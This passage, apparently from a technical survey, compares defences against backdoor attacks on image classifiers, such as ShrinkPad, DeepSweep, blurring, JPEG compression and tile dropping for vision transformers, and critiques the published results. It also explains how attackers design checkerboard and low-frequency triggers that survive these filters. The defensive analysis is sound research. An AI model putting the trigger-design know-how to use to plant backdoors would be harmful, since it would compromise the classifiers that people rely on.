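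This could be why the label-consistent attack kept a higher ASR than the *BadNets* patch at every ShrinkPad setting, on both networks. On VGG-19 with ShrinkPad-2, its ASR was 67.1%, against 22.7% for the *BadNets* patch. But the attacks also differ in opacity, in the number of poisoned images and in whether the labels are correct, and Li and colleagues did not test whether one corner of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor.

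### Comparison with costlier defences

The other three defences in the table involve much more work. Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that would make the network assign that label to any image. An unusually small pattern is probably a trigger, and the defender can retrain the network to ignore it. The autoencoder is a second network that compresses each image and rebuilds it, ideally without the trigger, before classification.

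Each defence had a weakness. Fine-pruning removed the *BadNets* backdoor completely from ResNet-34 but left the label-consistent attack with an ASR of 18.9%. Against the same attack on VGG-19, it cut the ASR to 0.1% but also lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 72.6%. Neural Cleanse never left an ASR above 1.4%, the best record of any defence here, though it reduced clean accuracy by 8.6 points in one VGG-19 test. The autoencoder reduced clean accuracy by between 4.7 and 6.6 points in every test, while ShrinkPad-4 never reduced it by more than 4.3 points. Flip reduced it even less but was useless against one of the three attacks.

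*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of the study, concludes that the simple transformations generally have higher clean accuracy and a lower ASR than the autoencoder. ShrinkPad-4 had higher clean accuracy in all six tests, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. But its ASR was lower in only three of them, and against the label-consistent attack the autoencoder had the lower ASR on both networks.

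The comparison with fine-pruning isn't quite like for like. The full method briefly retrains the network after removing neurons, but Li and colleagues left this step out because they found that even one pass through the training data could bring the backdoor back. They also used half of the test images to decide how many neurons to remove, so they measured the results only on the other half.

The defences also require different kinds of access. Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse need the network's weights and a supply of clean images. Li, Ya and colleagues (2023) note in *BackdoorBox* that the autoencoder can protect a classifier whose weights are hidden, but that the defender needs images to train the autoencoder. Flip and ShrinkPad need neither the weights nor extra images.

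Neural Cleanse took about 22 hours on ResNet-34 and 8 hours on VGG-19, using a single graphics card from 2016. The zeros for Flip and ShrinkPad include only training time, and both add a little work to every classification. Ahlers and colleagues measured roughly 3 to 5 milliseconds per image for ShrinkPad. At 5 milliseconds each, 120,000 images would take 600 seconds, the same time that fine-pruning needed once. A pruned network then classifies images without any extra step.

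ShrinkPad is very fast and uses little memory compared with other defences that change each incoming image. In *SemPurify*'s tests on larger photographs, it took 4.7 milliseconds per image and used about 100 megabytes of graphics memory. Five methods that use other neural networks to repair the image took 0.2 to 15 seconds and needed at least four times as much memory.

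## Does combining several transformations work better than using one?

Flip fails against a symmetrical trigger, and ShrinkPad sometimes puts a patch back almost where it started. A trigger that still works after one transformation may fail after several, but each extra transformation also further damages the object in the picture. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPSWEEP*, tested 71 image functions to find a combination that works against many kinds of trigger. Their best combination reduced the ASR to an average of 5.3% over eight attacks, but they also had to retrain the network on transformed images.

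### How DeepSweep picks its transformations

Of the 71 functions, 22 move, crop or bend the image, 16 compress or simplify it, and 27 add noise or change the colours. The other six are more elaborate procedures from research on adversarial examples.

Qiu and colleagues used three backdoored networks for the search and tested the result on five others. One of the three classifies faces from PubFig, and its trigger is a faint watermark across the whole picture. The other two classify CIFAR-10 images and have triggers that resemble adversarial examples. The L2 trigger can alter any number of pixels but keeps the total change small, so it is nearly invisible. The L0 trigger can alter only a few pixels, but by any amount, and forms a visible pattern in the bottom right corner.

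Qiu and colleagues first tested each function by itself, applying it to 200 clean images and 200 triggered ones for each of the three networks. They rejected any function that did not keep clean accuracy above 70% on all three networks, then ranked the rest by average ASR and kept the top six.

| Function | What it does | ASR, L2 | ASR, L0 | ASR, watermark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
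| Random affine transformation | Shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random | 64.5% | 25.0% | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Gamma compression with median filter | Brightens the image, then gives each pixel the median value of the 5×5 block around it | 68.0% | 28.5% | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| Median filter on a smaller image | Shrinks to 80%, filters, enlarges again | 67.0% | 50.5% | 83.9% | 67.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | Works like ShrinkPad, with a random amount of shrinking | 65.0% | 62.5% | 94.0% | 73.8% |
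| Gamma extension with median filter | Changes the contrast, shrinks to 75%, filters, enlarges again | 71.5% | 64.5% | 99.0% | 78.3% |
| Optical distortion | Bends straight lines towards the centre | 97.0% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 89.2% |

Even the best single function left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 58.3%. Optical distortion hardly worked, and its three ASR results average 95%, not the published 89.2%. It still ranked in the top six, which suggests that few functions could disrupt these triggers without also pushing clean accuracy below 70%.

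Qiu and colleagues believe that gamma compression helps the median filter smooth the image. That is doubtful for the version that only brightens the image before filtering. Brightening changes the 25 values in a block but not their order, so the same pixel is the median either way. The median filter acts as a low-pass filter and probably accounts for most of the combination's effect.

After choosing the six functions, Qiu and colleagues applied all of them in sequence to 10,000 clean images. They fine-tuned each backdoored network on the transformed images, continuing its training for five passes through them. They then tried every subset of the six functions as the test-time transformation and chose the combination of the two highest-ranked median filters and the random affine transformation.

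### Random shifting, rotation and scaling

The random affine transformation draws new values for every image. It shifts the picture by up to 16% of its width and 16% of its height, rotates it by up to 4 degrees in either direction, and rescales it to between 84% and 116% of its size. It then crops an enlarged picture or pads a reduced one to restore the original dimensions. If the cropping and padding are centred, a point at position *p* moves to

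$$p' = c + s\,R_\theta\,(p + d - c)$$

where *c* is the centre of the image, *d* the random shift, *R* a rotation by the random angle *θ*, and *s* the random scale.

On a 32-pixel image, the shift can be up to 5.1 pixels along each axis. A 4-degree rotation moves a patch in the corner by about another 1.4 pixels, and shrinking to 84% pulls it about 2.3 pixels towards the centre on each axis. The shift alone leaves the patch within one pixel of its old position on both axes only about 4% of the time, compared with 16% for ShrinkPad-4. It can also push a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner completely out of the picture, which happens about 37% of the time, when the shift is at least three pixels to the right or downwards. Flip and ShrinkPad always keep the patch in view.

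The limits are percentages of the image size, so the transformation is equally strong on larger images. On a 224-pixel photograph, the shift can reach 36 pixels, whereas ShrinkPad-4 still removes only four pixels.

### Transforming the test images, retraining, or both

Qiu and colleagues compared several ways of using the chosen functions. The table gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

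| Treatment | L2 trigger | L0 trigger | PubFig watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% (90.0%) | 99.0% (89.5%) | 100% (96.0%) |
| Six functions at test time only | 42.0% (61.0%) | 13.5% (64.5%) | 36.0% (40.0%) |
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0% (78.5%) | 11.0% (80.0%) | 0% (90.0%) |
| Fine-tuning, six functions at test time | 20.5% (79.0%) | 8.0% (80.5%) | 1.0% (84.0%) |
| Fine-tuning, three functions at test time | 18.0% (81.0%) | 8.0% (82.5%) | 1.0% (91.0%) |

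Without fine-tuning, the six functions together stopped more attacks than any one of them, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 30.5%. But average clean accuracy dropped to about 55%, while the random affine transformation alone kept it near 80%. *REFINE* (Chen et al.) describes this trade-off.

For all three triggers, fine-tuning alone had a lower ASR and a much higher clean accuracy than the six functions alone, so it seems to account for most of the improvement. The distorted training images probably matter as well, because ordinary fine-tuning did far worse. When Qiu and colleagues pruned the networks and fine-tuned them for one pass in the usual way, the ASRs were 93.5%, 81.0% and 100%. The comparison is rough because their own method used five passes and no pruning.

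Transforming the test images was still essential in at least one case. For a square trigger on PubFig, fine-tuning alone could leave an ASR of 100%, and adding the three test-time functions reduced it to 1.5%. Qiu and colleagues do not report how well these functions work without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well a milder combination would protect an unchanged network.

The evidence for choosing three functions over six is also weak. With only 200 images per measurement, an ASR near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and one near 5% a margin of about three. The search required the smaller set to lower the average ASR by at least one point, but in the published results the average falls by only 0.8 points, from 9.8% to 9.0%, which is well within the margin of error. The smaller set does require less computation.

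Fine-tuning removes much of the original defence's appeal because the defender must be able to change the weights, which rules out a model behind a web service. It also uses 10,000 clean images, equivalent to a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set and about 90% of the PubFig training images in these experiments. A defender with that much clean data could consider training a new network instead.

### Flip and ShrinkPad on the same eight attacks

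Qiu and colleagues also tested Flip and ShrinkPad-4 without fine-tuning. Four of the eight attacks use an ordinary square in the corner as the trigger. In one of these four, the "all-to-all" attack, the square makes the network label each image as the next class in the list instead of giving every image the same label.

| Trigger and dataset | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-4 | DeepSweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
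| Square, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Square, PubFig | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Square, GTSRB | 98.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| Square, CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 67.0% | 2.0% | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| L0 pattern, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 8.0% |
| L2 pattern, CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 96.5% | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 88.0% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Watermark, PubFig | 100% | 38.5% | 99.5% | 1.0% |
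| Average | 95.4% | 41.7% | 50.2% | 5.3% |

*DEEPSWEEP* contains two sets of results for the watermark on CIFAR-10. Only the set given above matches the published averages. The other repeats the L2 figures exactly, which looks like a copying error.

Against the four square triggers, Flip reduced the average attack success rate to 3.3%, close to DeepSweep's 2.8%, but it also cut clean accuracy on the traffic signs by more than 40 points. DeepSweep's large advantage comes from the other four triggers. Three of these cover the whole image, so moving the image can't separate the trigger from its surroundings.

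The L0 result is harder to explain. Flip and ShrinkPad should work best on small static corner patterns like the L0 trigger, yet both left the ASR above 97%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the failures to complex triggers such as watermarks or imperceptible changes, but they describe the L0 pattern as visible and local.

Moving the trigger may have had little effect because of how Qiu and colleagues chose the target label. They showed the trigger to a clean network and used its prediction, "deer", as the target. A network may recognise a pattern that already resembles a deer in many positions. The random affine transformation, which can push the pattern out of the picture, reduced the ASR to 25%, and the best median filter, which erases small details, reduced it to 28.5%. Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their result shows that a small trigger in a fixed corner does not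 always depend on its position.

The random affine transformation may also do less against newer attacks. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), the attacker plants the backdoor by changing only the labels of training images. Six triggers on CIFAR-10 had ASRs of 73.8% to 94.1% before an affine transformation and 49.8% to 89.5% after it, and the ASR rose for two of them. Because no training images are stamped with the trigger, the network is less likely to tie it to one exact position.

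### Using several random versions of an image

A random transformation gives a slightly different picture each time, so a defender could classify many versions of an image and combine the predictions. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) examines this practice, called test-time augmentation, on medical images without backdoors. Even with mild transformations (flips, small rotations and modest colour changes), using 50 versions of each image reduced a small convolutional network's accuracy on bowel tissue from 88.1% to 59.6%, and adding more versions made the losses worse.

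The likely cause is batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using averages recorded during training. Transformed images have different averages, so the rescaling is slightly wrong. This may also explain why fine-tuning on transformed images preserved so much accuracy in DeepSweep.

Combining predictions from several transformed versions of an image does not necessarily improve security. If the trigger survives in most versions, a majority vote will give the attacker's label more reliably than a single random version would.

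### Repairing the image after the transformation

Newer methods combine a step that damages the image with one that repairs it, so the network doesn't have to be changed. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) first compared ten transformations on CIFAR-10, following each with a rough inverse where possible. Halving the image size and enlarging it again lowered the average ASR most, though the comparison used only 100 images.

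The full method first shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail. If this changes the predicted label, the defence accepts the new label. Otherwise, it divides the image's frequencies into bands, removes one band at a time, and checks whether any of the resulting images gets a different label. If none does, it treats the image as clean and keeps the original.

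Miah and Bi tested each stage separately on 1,000 images per attack. The table shows the ASR for five of the nine attacks and the average for all nine.

| Trigger | Resizing only | Frequency filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 4.0% | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| Blended | 3.8% | 84.2% | 1.4% |
| WaNet | 6.6% | 98.2% | 4.3% |
| SIG | 95.3% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 94.4% | 21.1% | 11.1% |
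| Average of nine | 26.0% | 72.9% | 5.7% |

The combination works because the stages tend to fail on different triggers. SIG is the exception. The filter alone worked much better against it than both stages together, and also recovered the true label for 63.2% of triggered images, compared with 48.4% for the combination. Almost all SIG images kept the attacker's label after resizing and went on to the filter, so the resizing must have made the filter less effective. Perhaps the super-resolution network spread the wave pattern over several bands, while the filter removes only one.

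In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, the two-stage method had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 7.2% over ten attacks and a poisoned accuracy of 82.1%, while ShrinkPad had an ASR of 39.0% and a poisoned accuracy of 36.0%. The two-stage method was less reliable on traffic signs, where the *BadNets* patch still had an ASR of 54.4%.

*SemPurify* describes a method that blurs the image and then restores it with an image-generating model, guided by a separate network that identifies the contents of the original picture. Over five attacks on CIFAR-10, its average ASR was 1.2%, compared with 21.9% for ShrinkPad. A single enhanced attack accounts for most of ShrinkPad's average, which is under 5% without it. Poisoned accuracy is a more informative comparison, at 85.0% for blurring with restoration and 43.5% for ShrinkPad. Blurring with restoration takes about half a second per image and nearly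 6 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### Dropping and shuffling parts of an image

A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles and learns how they relate to each other. Researchers usually call these tiles "patches", which can be confused with patch triggers. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2023) found in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* that random changes to the tiles can expose a triggered image.

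One defence for vision transformers combines two tests. PatchDrop removes random tiles from the image. A clean image usually keeps its label because the transformer can still recognise the object, but the prediction often changes if a removed tile contained a patch trigger. PatchShuffle rearranges all the tiles, which makes ordinary objects hard to recognise. A whole-image trigger can survive the shuffling, so an unchanged label is suspicious.

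The defence repeats each test *T* times and counts how often the prediction *f* differs from the original one. For PatchDrop, with *Dₜ* as the random removal in trial *t*, the count is

$$F_d(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \neq f(D_t(x))\big]$$

Doan and colleagues count an image as triggered if its PatchDrop count is above the 90th percentile or its PatchShuffle count is below the 10th, with both limits set using fewer than 1,000 clean images. The table compares a vision transformer with ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The ReFool attack uses a faint reflection across the image as its trigger.

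| Attack and dataset | Triggers detected, transformer | False alarms, transformer | Triggers detected, ResNet-18 | False alarms, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 0.5% | 88.8% | 10.7% |
| *BadNets*, GTSRB | 94.9% | 1.2% | 93.8% | 10.0% |
| *BadNets*, Tiny-ImageNet | 95.8% | 35.3% | 99.0% | 43.5% |
| ReFool, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 16.8% | 48.9% | 10.7% |
| ReFool, GTSRB | 84.1% | 4.4% | 80.2% | 3.4% |
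| ReFool, Tiny-ImageNet | 90.9% | 12.3% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

The tests work better on transformers, although they wrongly flagged more than a third of clean Tiny-ImageNet images in the *BadNets* experiment. Doan and colleagues also used the method to clean a poisoned training set. They trained a network for 50 passes, removed every image that looked suspicious, and trained again. For the transformer with a patch trigger, the ASR fell to 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, roughly the same as guessing. Clean accuracy changed by about one point at most.

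*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on eight newer or different attacks on transformers and found many more false alarms. The method detected 76% to 100% of triggered images in seven cases but flagged 17% to 27% of clean ones. In one experiment, with 458 triggered images and 8,686 clean ones, these rates amount to about 415 correct alarms and 1,600 false ones. The repeated predictions took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per image.

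The method detected none of the triggered images in the label-consistent attack. If the trigger had its usual four copies, PatchDrop would rarely remove all of them, so the label would stay the same, as it does for a clean image. PatchShuffle would move the copies away from the corners, and the label would probably change, which is also what happens with a clean image.

Detection also leaves a flagged image without a usable label. Miah and Bi's two-stage method provides one, and they also tested it on a vision transformer. The attack success rate fell to 17.5% for the BadNets patch, 1.4% for Blended and 5.2% for WaNet, with poisoned accuracies of 78.2%, 68.0% and 65.5%. But that transformer was a weak classifier to begin with. Its clean accuracy was only 69% to 74% in these three cases, while the pre-trained transformers in Doan and colleagues' experiments reached about 98% on the same dataset.

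## Which triggers do blurring and resizing remove?

Blurring an image, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, can erase a trigger made of fine detail. Smooth patterns spread over the whole image usually survive. Whether a patch survives depends on its size and on the filter. Unlike Flip and ShrinkPad, these operations don't move the trigger, so they can only work by changing how it looks.

### How each operation changes a pattern

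A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A neighbour *i* columns and *j* rows away gets the weight

$$G(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{i^2 + j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *σ* is the width of the blur and *Z* makes the weights add up to 1. The grid of weights is called the kernel. In a 3×3 kernel of width 1, the middle pixel has 20% of the weight, the four pixels beside it have about 12% each, and the four diagonal ones have 7.5% each.

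This blur turns a solid white 3×3 square on a grey background of value 100 into a soft white spot. The middle of the square stays at 255, while its sides fall to about 213 and its corners to about 182. A network may well still recognise it. If the square alternates between white and black pixels instead, the blur lowers its white middle from 255 to about 129 and removes most of the pattern.

A median filter keeps the middle value in each window. With a 3×3 window, it removes only the four corners of the solid white square. A 5×5 window erases the whole square, because at most 9 of the 25 values in any window are white.

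The median filter does much worse against a regular checkerboard. On a plain background, a 3×3 window centred on a light pixel holds five light pixels and four dark ones, so the median is light and the pattern passes through unchanged. Texture in real photographs disrupts this, but the example shows that a median filter works differently from a blur.

Halving an image with bilinear interpolation averages each 2×2 block into one pixel. In a checkerboard of single pixels, every block has two light and two dark pixels, so the pattern becomes flat grey, and ordinary enlargement can't restore it. A checkerboard of two-pixel squares survives if its squares line up with the blocks, but disappears if the squares are one pixel out of line.

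Triggers made of slow waves survive resizing better. The SIG trigger repeats six times across an image 32 pixels wide. Halving the width to 16 pixels leaves room for up to eight repeats, and the wave keeps about 83% of its contrast.

### Fine and coarse checkerboards

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, designed a trigger that is nearly the ideal target for a blur. Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar, so they looked for the pattern *g* that differs most from this. In simplified form, they maximised

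$$\sum_{(i,j)} (g_i - g_j)^2, \qquad -1 \le g_i \le 1$$

over all pairs of pixels that share a side. The solution is a checkerboard of single pixels. The attack adds 10 brightness levels to every other pixel, subtracts 10 from the rest, and keeps the correct labels. With only 20 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, the ASR was 95.72%.

The effect of a blur on this pattern is easy to calculate. Let *w* be the share of the weight that a three-pixel kernel gives to each side neighbour along a row. Both neighbours have the opposite sign from the middle pixel, so the row keeps (1 − 2*w*) − 2*w* = 1 − 4*w* of the contrast. The same happens along the columns, which leaves

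$$(1 - 4w)^2$$

With two-pixel squares, one neighbour has the same sign and the other the opposite sign. They cancel, leaving (1 − 2*w*)².

At width 0.5, *w* is about 0.107, so the fine checkerboard keeps 33% of its contrast and the coarse one keeps 62%. At width 1, *w* is about 0.274, so the fine one keeps 0.9% and the coarse one keeps 20%.

How much of a pattern the blur removes also depends on the size of the kernel. At width 1, a kernel large enough to hold the whole bell curve would leave only 0.02% of the fine pattern and 8.5% of the coarse one. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), which applies a Gaussian filter to images before training with few labels, uses a kernel of this kind that extends three times the width in each direction. Yang and colleagues used a 3×3 kernel at every width.

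The table lists the calculated contrast alongside the measured ASR on CIFAR-10. It includes mean filters, which weight every pixel in the window equally.

| Filter | Fine pattern left | ASR, fine | Coarse pattern left | ASR, coarse | ASR, coarse at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, width 0.5 | 33% | 95.97% | 62% | 43.50% | 90.91% |
| Gaussian, width 1 | 0.9% | 0.67% | 20% | 70.84% | 99.84% |
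| Gaussian, width 2 | 7.7% | 0.85% | 13% | 51.31% | 98.42% |
| Mean, 3×3 | 11% | 65.07% | 11% | 23.92% | 81.17% |
| Mean, 5×5 | 4% | 1.18% | 4% | 15.30% | 72.64% |

The results for the fine trigger fit the calculation fairly well. The attack worked when at least 11% of the contrast remained and failed at 7.7% or less. The results also show that a nominally stronger setting can remove less of the trigger. Raising the width from 1 to 2 without enlarging the kernel makes the nine weights nearly equal, which lets more of the fine checkerboard through.

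The results for the coarse trigger are harder to interpret. Its ASR at width 1 was 70.84%, rising to 97.51% when the attacker made the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time. But the attack also used 100 poisoned images instead of 20, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the larger squares, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Among the Gaussian settings, the ASR was also lowest at width 0.5, even though the most contrast remained there.

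### Were the networks trained on blurred images?

Yang and colleagues do not say whether they blurred the training images as well as the test images, but the odd result at width 0.5 suggests that they did. If the network had learned the trigger from sharp images, a stronger blur at test time should have lowered the ASR, but the ASR rose from 43.50% to 70.84%. If the network learned from blurred images, the blur may have helped by removing natural texture that competes with the trigger. Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the trigger's perfect ASR on face photographs, which have smoother backgrounds.

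Clean accuracy supports the same conclusion. It stayed between 92% and 95% at all three Gaussian widths. When *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) applied a 3×3 Gaussian filter only at test time, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from over 91% to between 66% and 72%.

Training on filtered images does not guarantee high accuracy, though. When Wang and colleagues filtered the training data in their tests of FTrojan, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 17.4 percentage points with the smallest Gaussian window. They describe filtering only the training images, so a mismatch with sharp test images may account for some of the loss.

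A defender who runs a finished network can only blur the incoming images, and the network learned the trigger at full sharpness. The coarse checkerboard might then do worse than 70.84%, and clean accuracy would probably be far below 93%. A defender who controls the training has other options, such as *FL-PBM* (2026), which discards the most suspicious training images and blurs only the moderately suspicious ones.

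### Larger photographs and JPEG

Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on 100 classes from ImageNet, with images 224 pixels wide. They used a stronger trigger of 16 brightness levels. Of the 1,300 images in the target class, they poisoned 520 for the fine trigger and 650 for the coarse trigger. Without a defence, the fine trigger had an ASR of 83.76%.

A blur of width 1 reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 12.53%, but the ASR rose to 42.31% when the test-time trigger was 1.5 times as strong. The coarse trigger had an ASR of 55.63%, or 84.39% at the greater strength. Clean accuracy was about 67.7%, roughly two points lower than without blur. A 3×3 kernel affects a one-pixel checkerboard equally at any image size, while the objects in a large photograph are much bigger than the kernel. Blurring may therefore remove single-pixel triggers with less loss of clean accuracy on large images.

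JPEG compression discards fine detail in a different way but produced a similar split between the two patterns. A lower quality setting means stronger compression.

| JPEG quality | Fine, CIFAR-10 | Coarse, CIFAR-10 | Fine, 100 classes | Coarse, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 44.77% | 52.81% | 53.68% | 50.12% |
| 85 | 0.64% | 47.54% | 0.16% | 40.83% |
| 75 | 0.80% | 23.87% | 0.21% | 31.61% |
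| 50 | 0.85% | 3.10% | 0.12% | 20.66% |

Compression at quality 50 looks sufficient against the coarse trigger on CIFAR-10 only at the trigger's original strength. Doubling that strength raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 3.10% to 52.67% at quality 50, and from 23.87% to 94.64% at quality 75. The fine trigger's ASR stayed below 1% at qualities 50 to 85, however much the attacker strengthened it.

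Yang and colleagues also removed the highest frequencies. They converted each CIFAR-10 image to a 32×32 grid of frequency strengths and set a square block in the high-frequency corner to zero. A 4×4 block reduced the fine trigger's ASR to 1.18%, with clean accuracy at 94.72%. Even a 16×16 block left the coarse trigger's ASR at 25.31%, or 88.43% when the trigger was twice as strong. That block contains only patterns that change quickly in both directions, and the coarse checkerboard lies on its edge, so much of the checkerboard remains.

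### Why many triggers leave high-frequency traces

Yang and colleagues chose their trigger for its rapid changes, but other attackers often add high frequencies unintentionally. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) used the discrete cosine transform to compare clean and triggered images, averaging the results over 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from PubFig. In clean images, the strength of each frequency component was roughly proportional to the inverse square of its frequency. All the triggers they examined added clearly visible high-frequency components.

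The frequency transform is linear, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's frequencies to the image's own. A small patch contains frequencies from low to high, and the low ones survive a blur, so blurring can leave a pale spot where the patch was.

The sharp outlines of the Hello Kitty cartoon are a more likely source of the Blended attack's high-frequency traces than the one Zeng and colleagues give. They attribute the traces to mixing two unrelated images, which increases the differences between neighbouring pixels. This seems incomplete, because the frequency transform is linear, so a mixture of two ordinary photographs should still have mostly low frequencies.

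The traces are strong enough to expose a trigger. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on the frequencies of clean images and of copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and overlays. The training data included none of the actual triggers, but the detector found 98.5% of triggered images on average. For the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10, it found 90.5%, and its overall accuracy implies false alarms on about 2% of clean images. A similar detector trained on pixels found 1.4% of these triggered images.

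The detector was much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 version to German traffic signs, it found 99.6% of the patches, but its overall accuracy was only 68.2%. Half of the test images were clean, so it must have wrongly flagged about 63% of them. Further training with 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies reduced this false-alarm rate to about 17%, but the detection rate for the Blended attack fell to 45.7%.

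### Triggers without fine detail

An attacker can avoid these traces, but simply blurring an existing trigger doesn't work very well. When Zeng and colleagues blurred five patch and photograph triggers, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 75.54%, and clean accuracy fell to 76.29%.

Their better method starts with a clean network and an empty trigger. For each image that does not yet get the target label, the algorithm calculates a small change *δ* that would push the network towards that label. It then blurs this change with a low-pass filter *g* and adds the result to the trigger. The finished trigger *r* goes into an image *x* as

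$$x' = M(x + \lambda r)$$

where *λ* sets the strength and *M* rescales the pixel values to the permitted range. Rescaling preserves the relative differences between pixels, whereas cutting off values that are too high or too low could create new edges. The smooth trigger had an ASR of 97.25% when a tenth of the training images were poisoned, and clean accuracy was 84.54%, about one point below normal.

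A trigger that has already passed through a low-pass filter should change little when it passes through another. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* tests this most clearly. Its attack, LFBA, searches for small changes to a few frequencies. The paper compares a version limited to low frequencies with one that can use the whole range, under the same search and limits. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 when only the test images are filtered.

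| Filter | *BadNets* patch | FTrojan | LFBA, all frequencies | LFBA, low frequencies | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 91–93% |
| Gaussian, 3×3 | 15.1% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 98.5% | 66–72% |
| Gaussian, 5×5 | 6.9% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 97.3% | 40–54% |
| Wiener, 3×3 | 96.0% | 10.5% | 6.9% | 98.2% | 69–72% |
| BM3D, mild setting | 98.4% | 15.8% | 13.6% | 99.1% | 87–88% |

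The low-frequency version remained effective after every filter. Even after a 5×5 Gaussian blur, which made the network misclassify nearly half of the clean images, the trigger worked 97.3% of the time. When the search could use all frequencies, it produced a trigger that was equally effective before filtering but about as fragile as FTrojan.

The patch did not survive the Gaussian blur, but it survived the Wiener filter and BM3D, which are designed to remove noise without blurring edges. The Wiener filter smooths less where an area varies strongly, and BM3D compares similar blocks across the image to separate structure from noise. Both probably treat a high-contrast patch as structure and preserve it. BM3D preserved clean accuracy much better than the others, so it could be useful against faint high-frequency triggers, but it does not protect against the patch, the most basic attack.

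*Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) found that networks learn low-frequency triggers less easily, so an attacker who avoids high frequencies has to make the trigger stronger and risks visible changes. The paper's own frequency-based trigger still had an ASR of 88.66% after a median filter and 86.12% after a Gaussian filter, with clean accuracy at 76.50% and 57.26%. LFBA's search seems to have reduced the risk of visible changes, since its low-frequency trigger altered the images less than FTrojan did by standard measures of visibility.

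### Shrinking, then enlarging with a pretrained network

*Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi's two-stage defence, starts with resizing because shrinking the image to half size and enlarging it again ranked first among the ten operations they tested. They tested these against the *BadNets* patch, Blended, WaNet, SIG and BppAttack. The other nine operations were blurring followed by sharpening, adding and then removing noise, JPEG compression at quality 50, median filtering, colour changes, and four transformations that bent, rotated, cropped or tilted the image.

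Blurring with sharpening came second and, like resizing, removes fine detail without moving the object. But with 100 images per attack, an ASR near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the trial supports the general choice better than the exact ranking.

The finished defence goes beyond plain resizing by enlarging the image with Real-ESRGAN, a network that other researchers trained to turn small or damaged pictures into sharp ones. Miah and Bi expect this network to redraw the object but not the trigger, because it has learned what natural images look like and the trigger looks like nothing in its training data.

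Used alone, this first stage reduced the ASR of the *BadNets* patch, which was 6×6 pixels here, to 4.0%, and the classifier gave 91.9% of the triggered images their true label. For BppAttack, the ASR was 2.4%, and the classifier gave 90.7% of the triggered images their true label. The label-consistent attack's ASR dropped to 0%.

SIG and the low-frequency trigger kept ASRs above 94%, with poisoned accuracies of only 4.4% and 7.5%. The low-frequency trigger's survival is unsurprising because it is the smooth attack of Zeng and colleagues. Miah and Bi attribute SIG's resistance to high-frequency components spread across the image. If they used the usual six repeats of the wave, SIG more plausibly survived because its frequency is low enough for an image half the size to preserve it.

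The choice of enlarging network has a large effect on the ASR. Miah and Bi also tested the complete defence with SwinIR, another pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, the ASR for Blended was 2.3% with Real-ESRGAN and 16.4% with SwinIR, while for SIG it was 35.6% with Real-ESRGAN and 1.1% with SwinIR. Results for *Lite-BD* are therefore weak evidence of what ordinary enlargement would achieve.

A network that restores a blurred image can also restore the trigger. The defence ZIP blurs an image and then repairs it with a diffusion model. In Miah and Bi's comparison, ZIP reduced the ASR to 6.4% for Blended and 5.4% for WaNet, but the *BadNets* patch still worked 100% of the time. They suspect that the diffusion model reconstructed the 6×6 patch from what remained after blurring.

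Shrinking the image further removes more of the trigger, but it also leaves less of the object for the network to redraw. In Miah and Bi's tests on CIFAR-10, smaller scaling factors lowered both the ASR and the poisoned accuracy, and they recommend an intermediate value.

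## When does JPEG compression remove a trigger?

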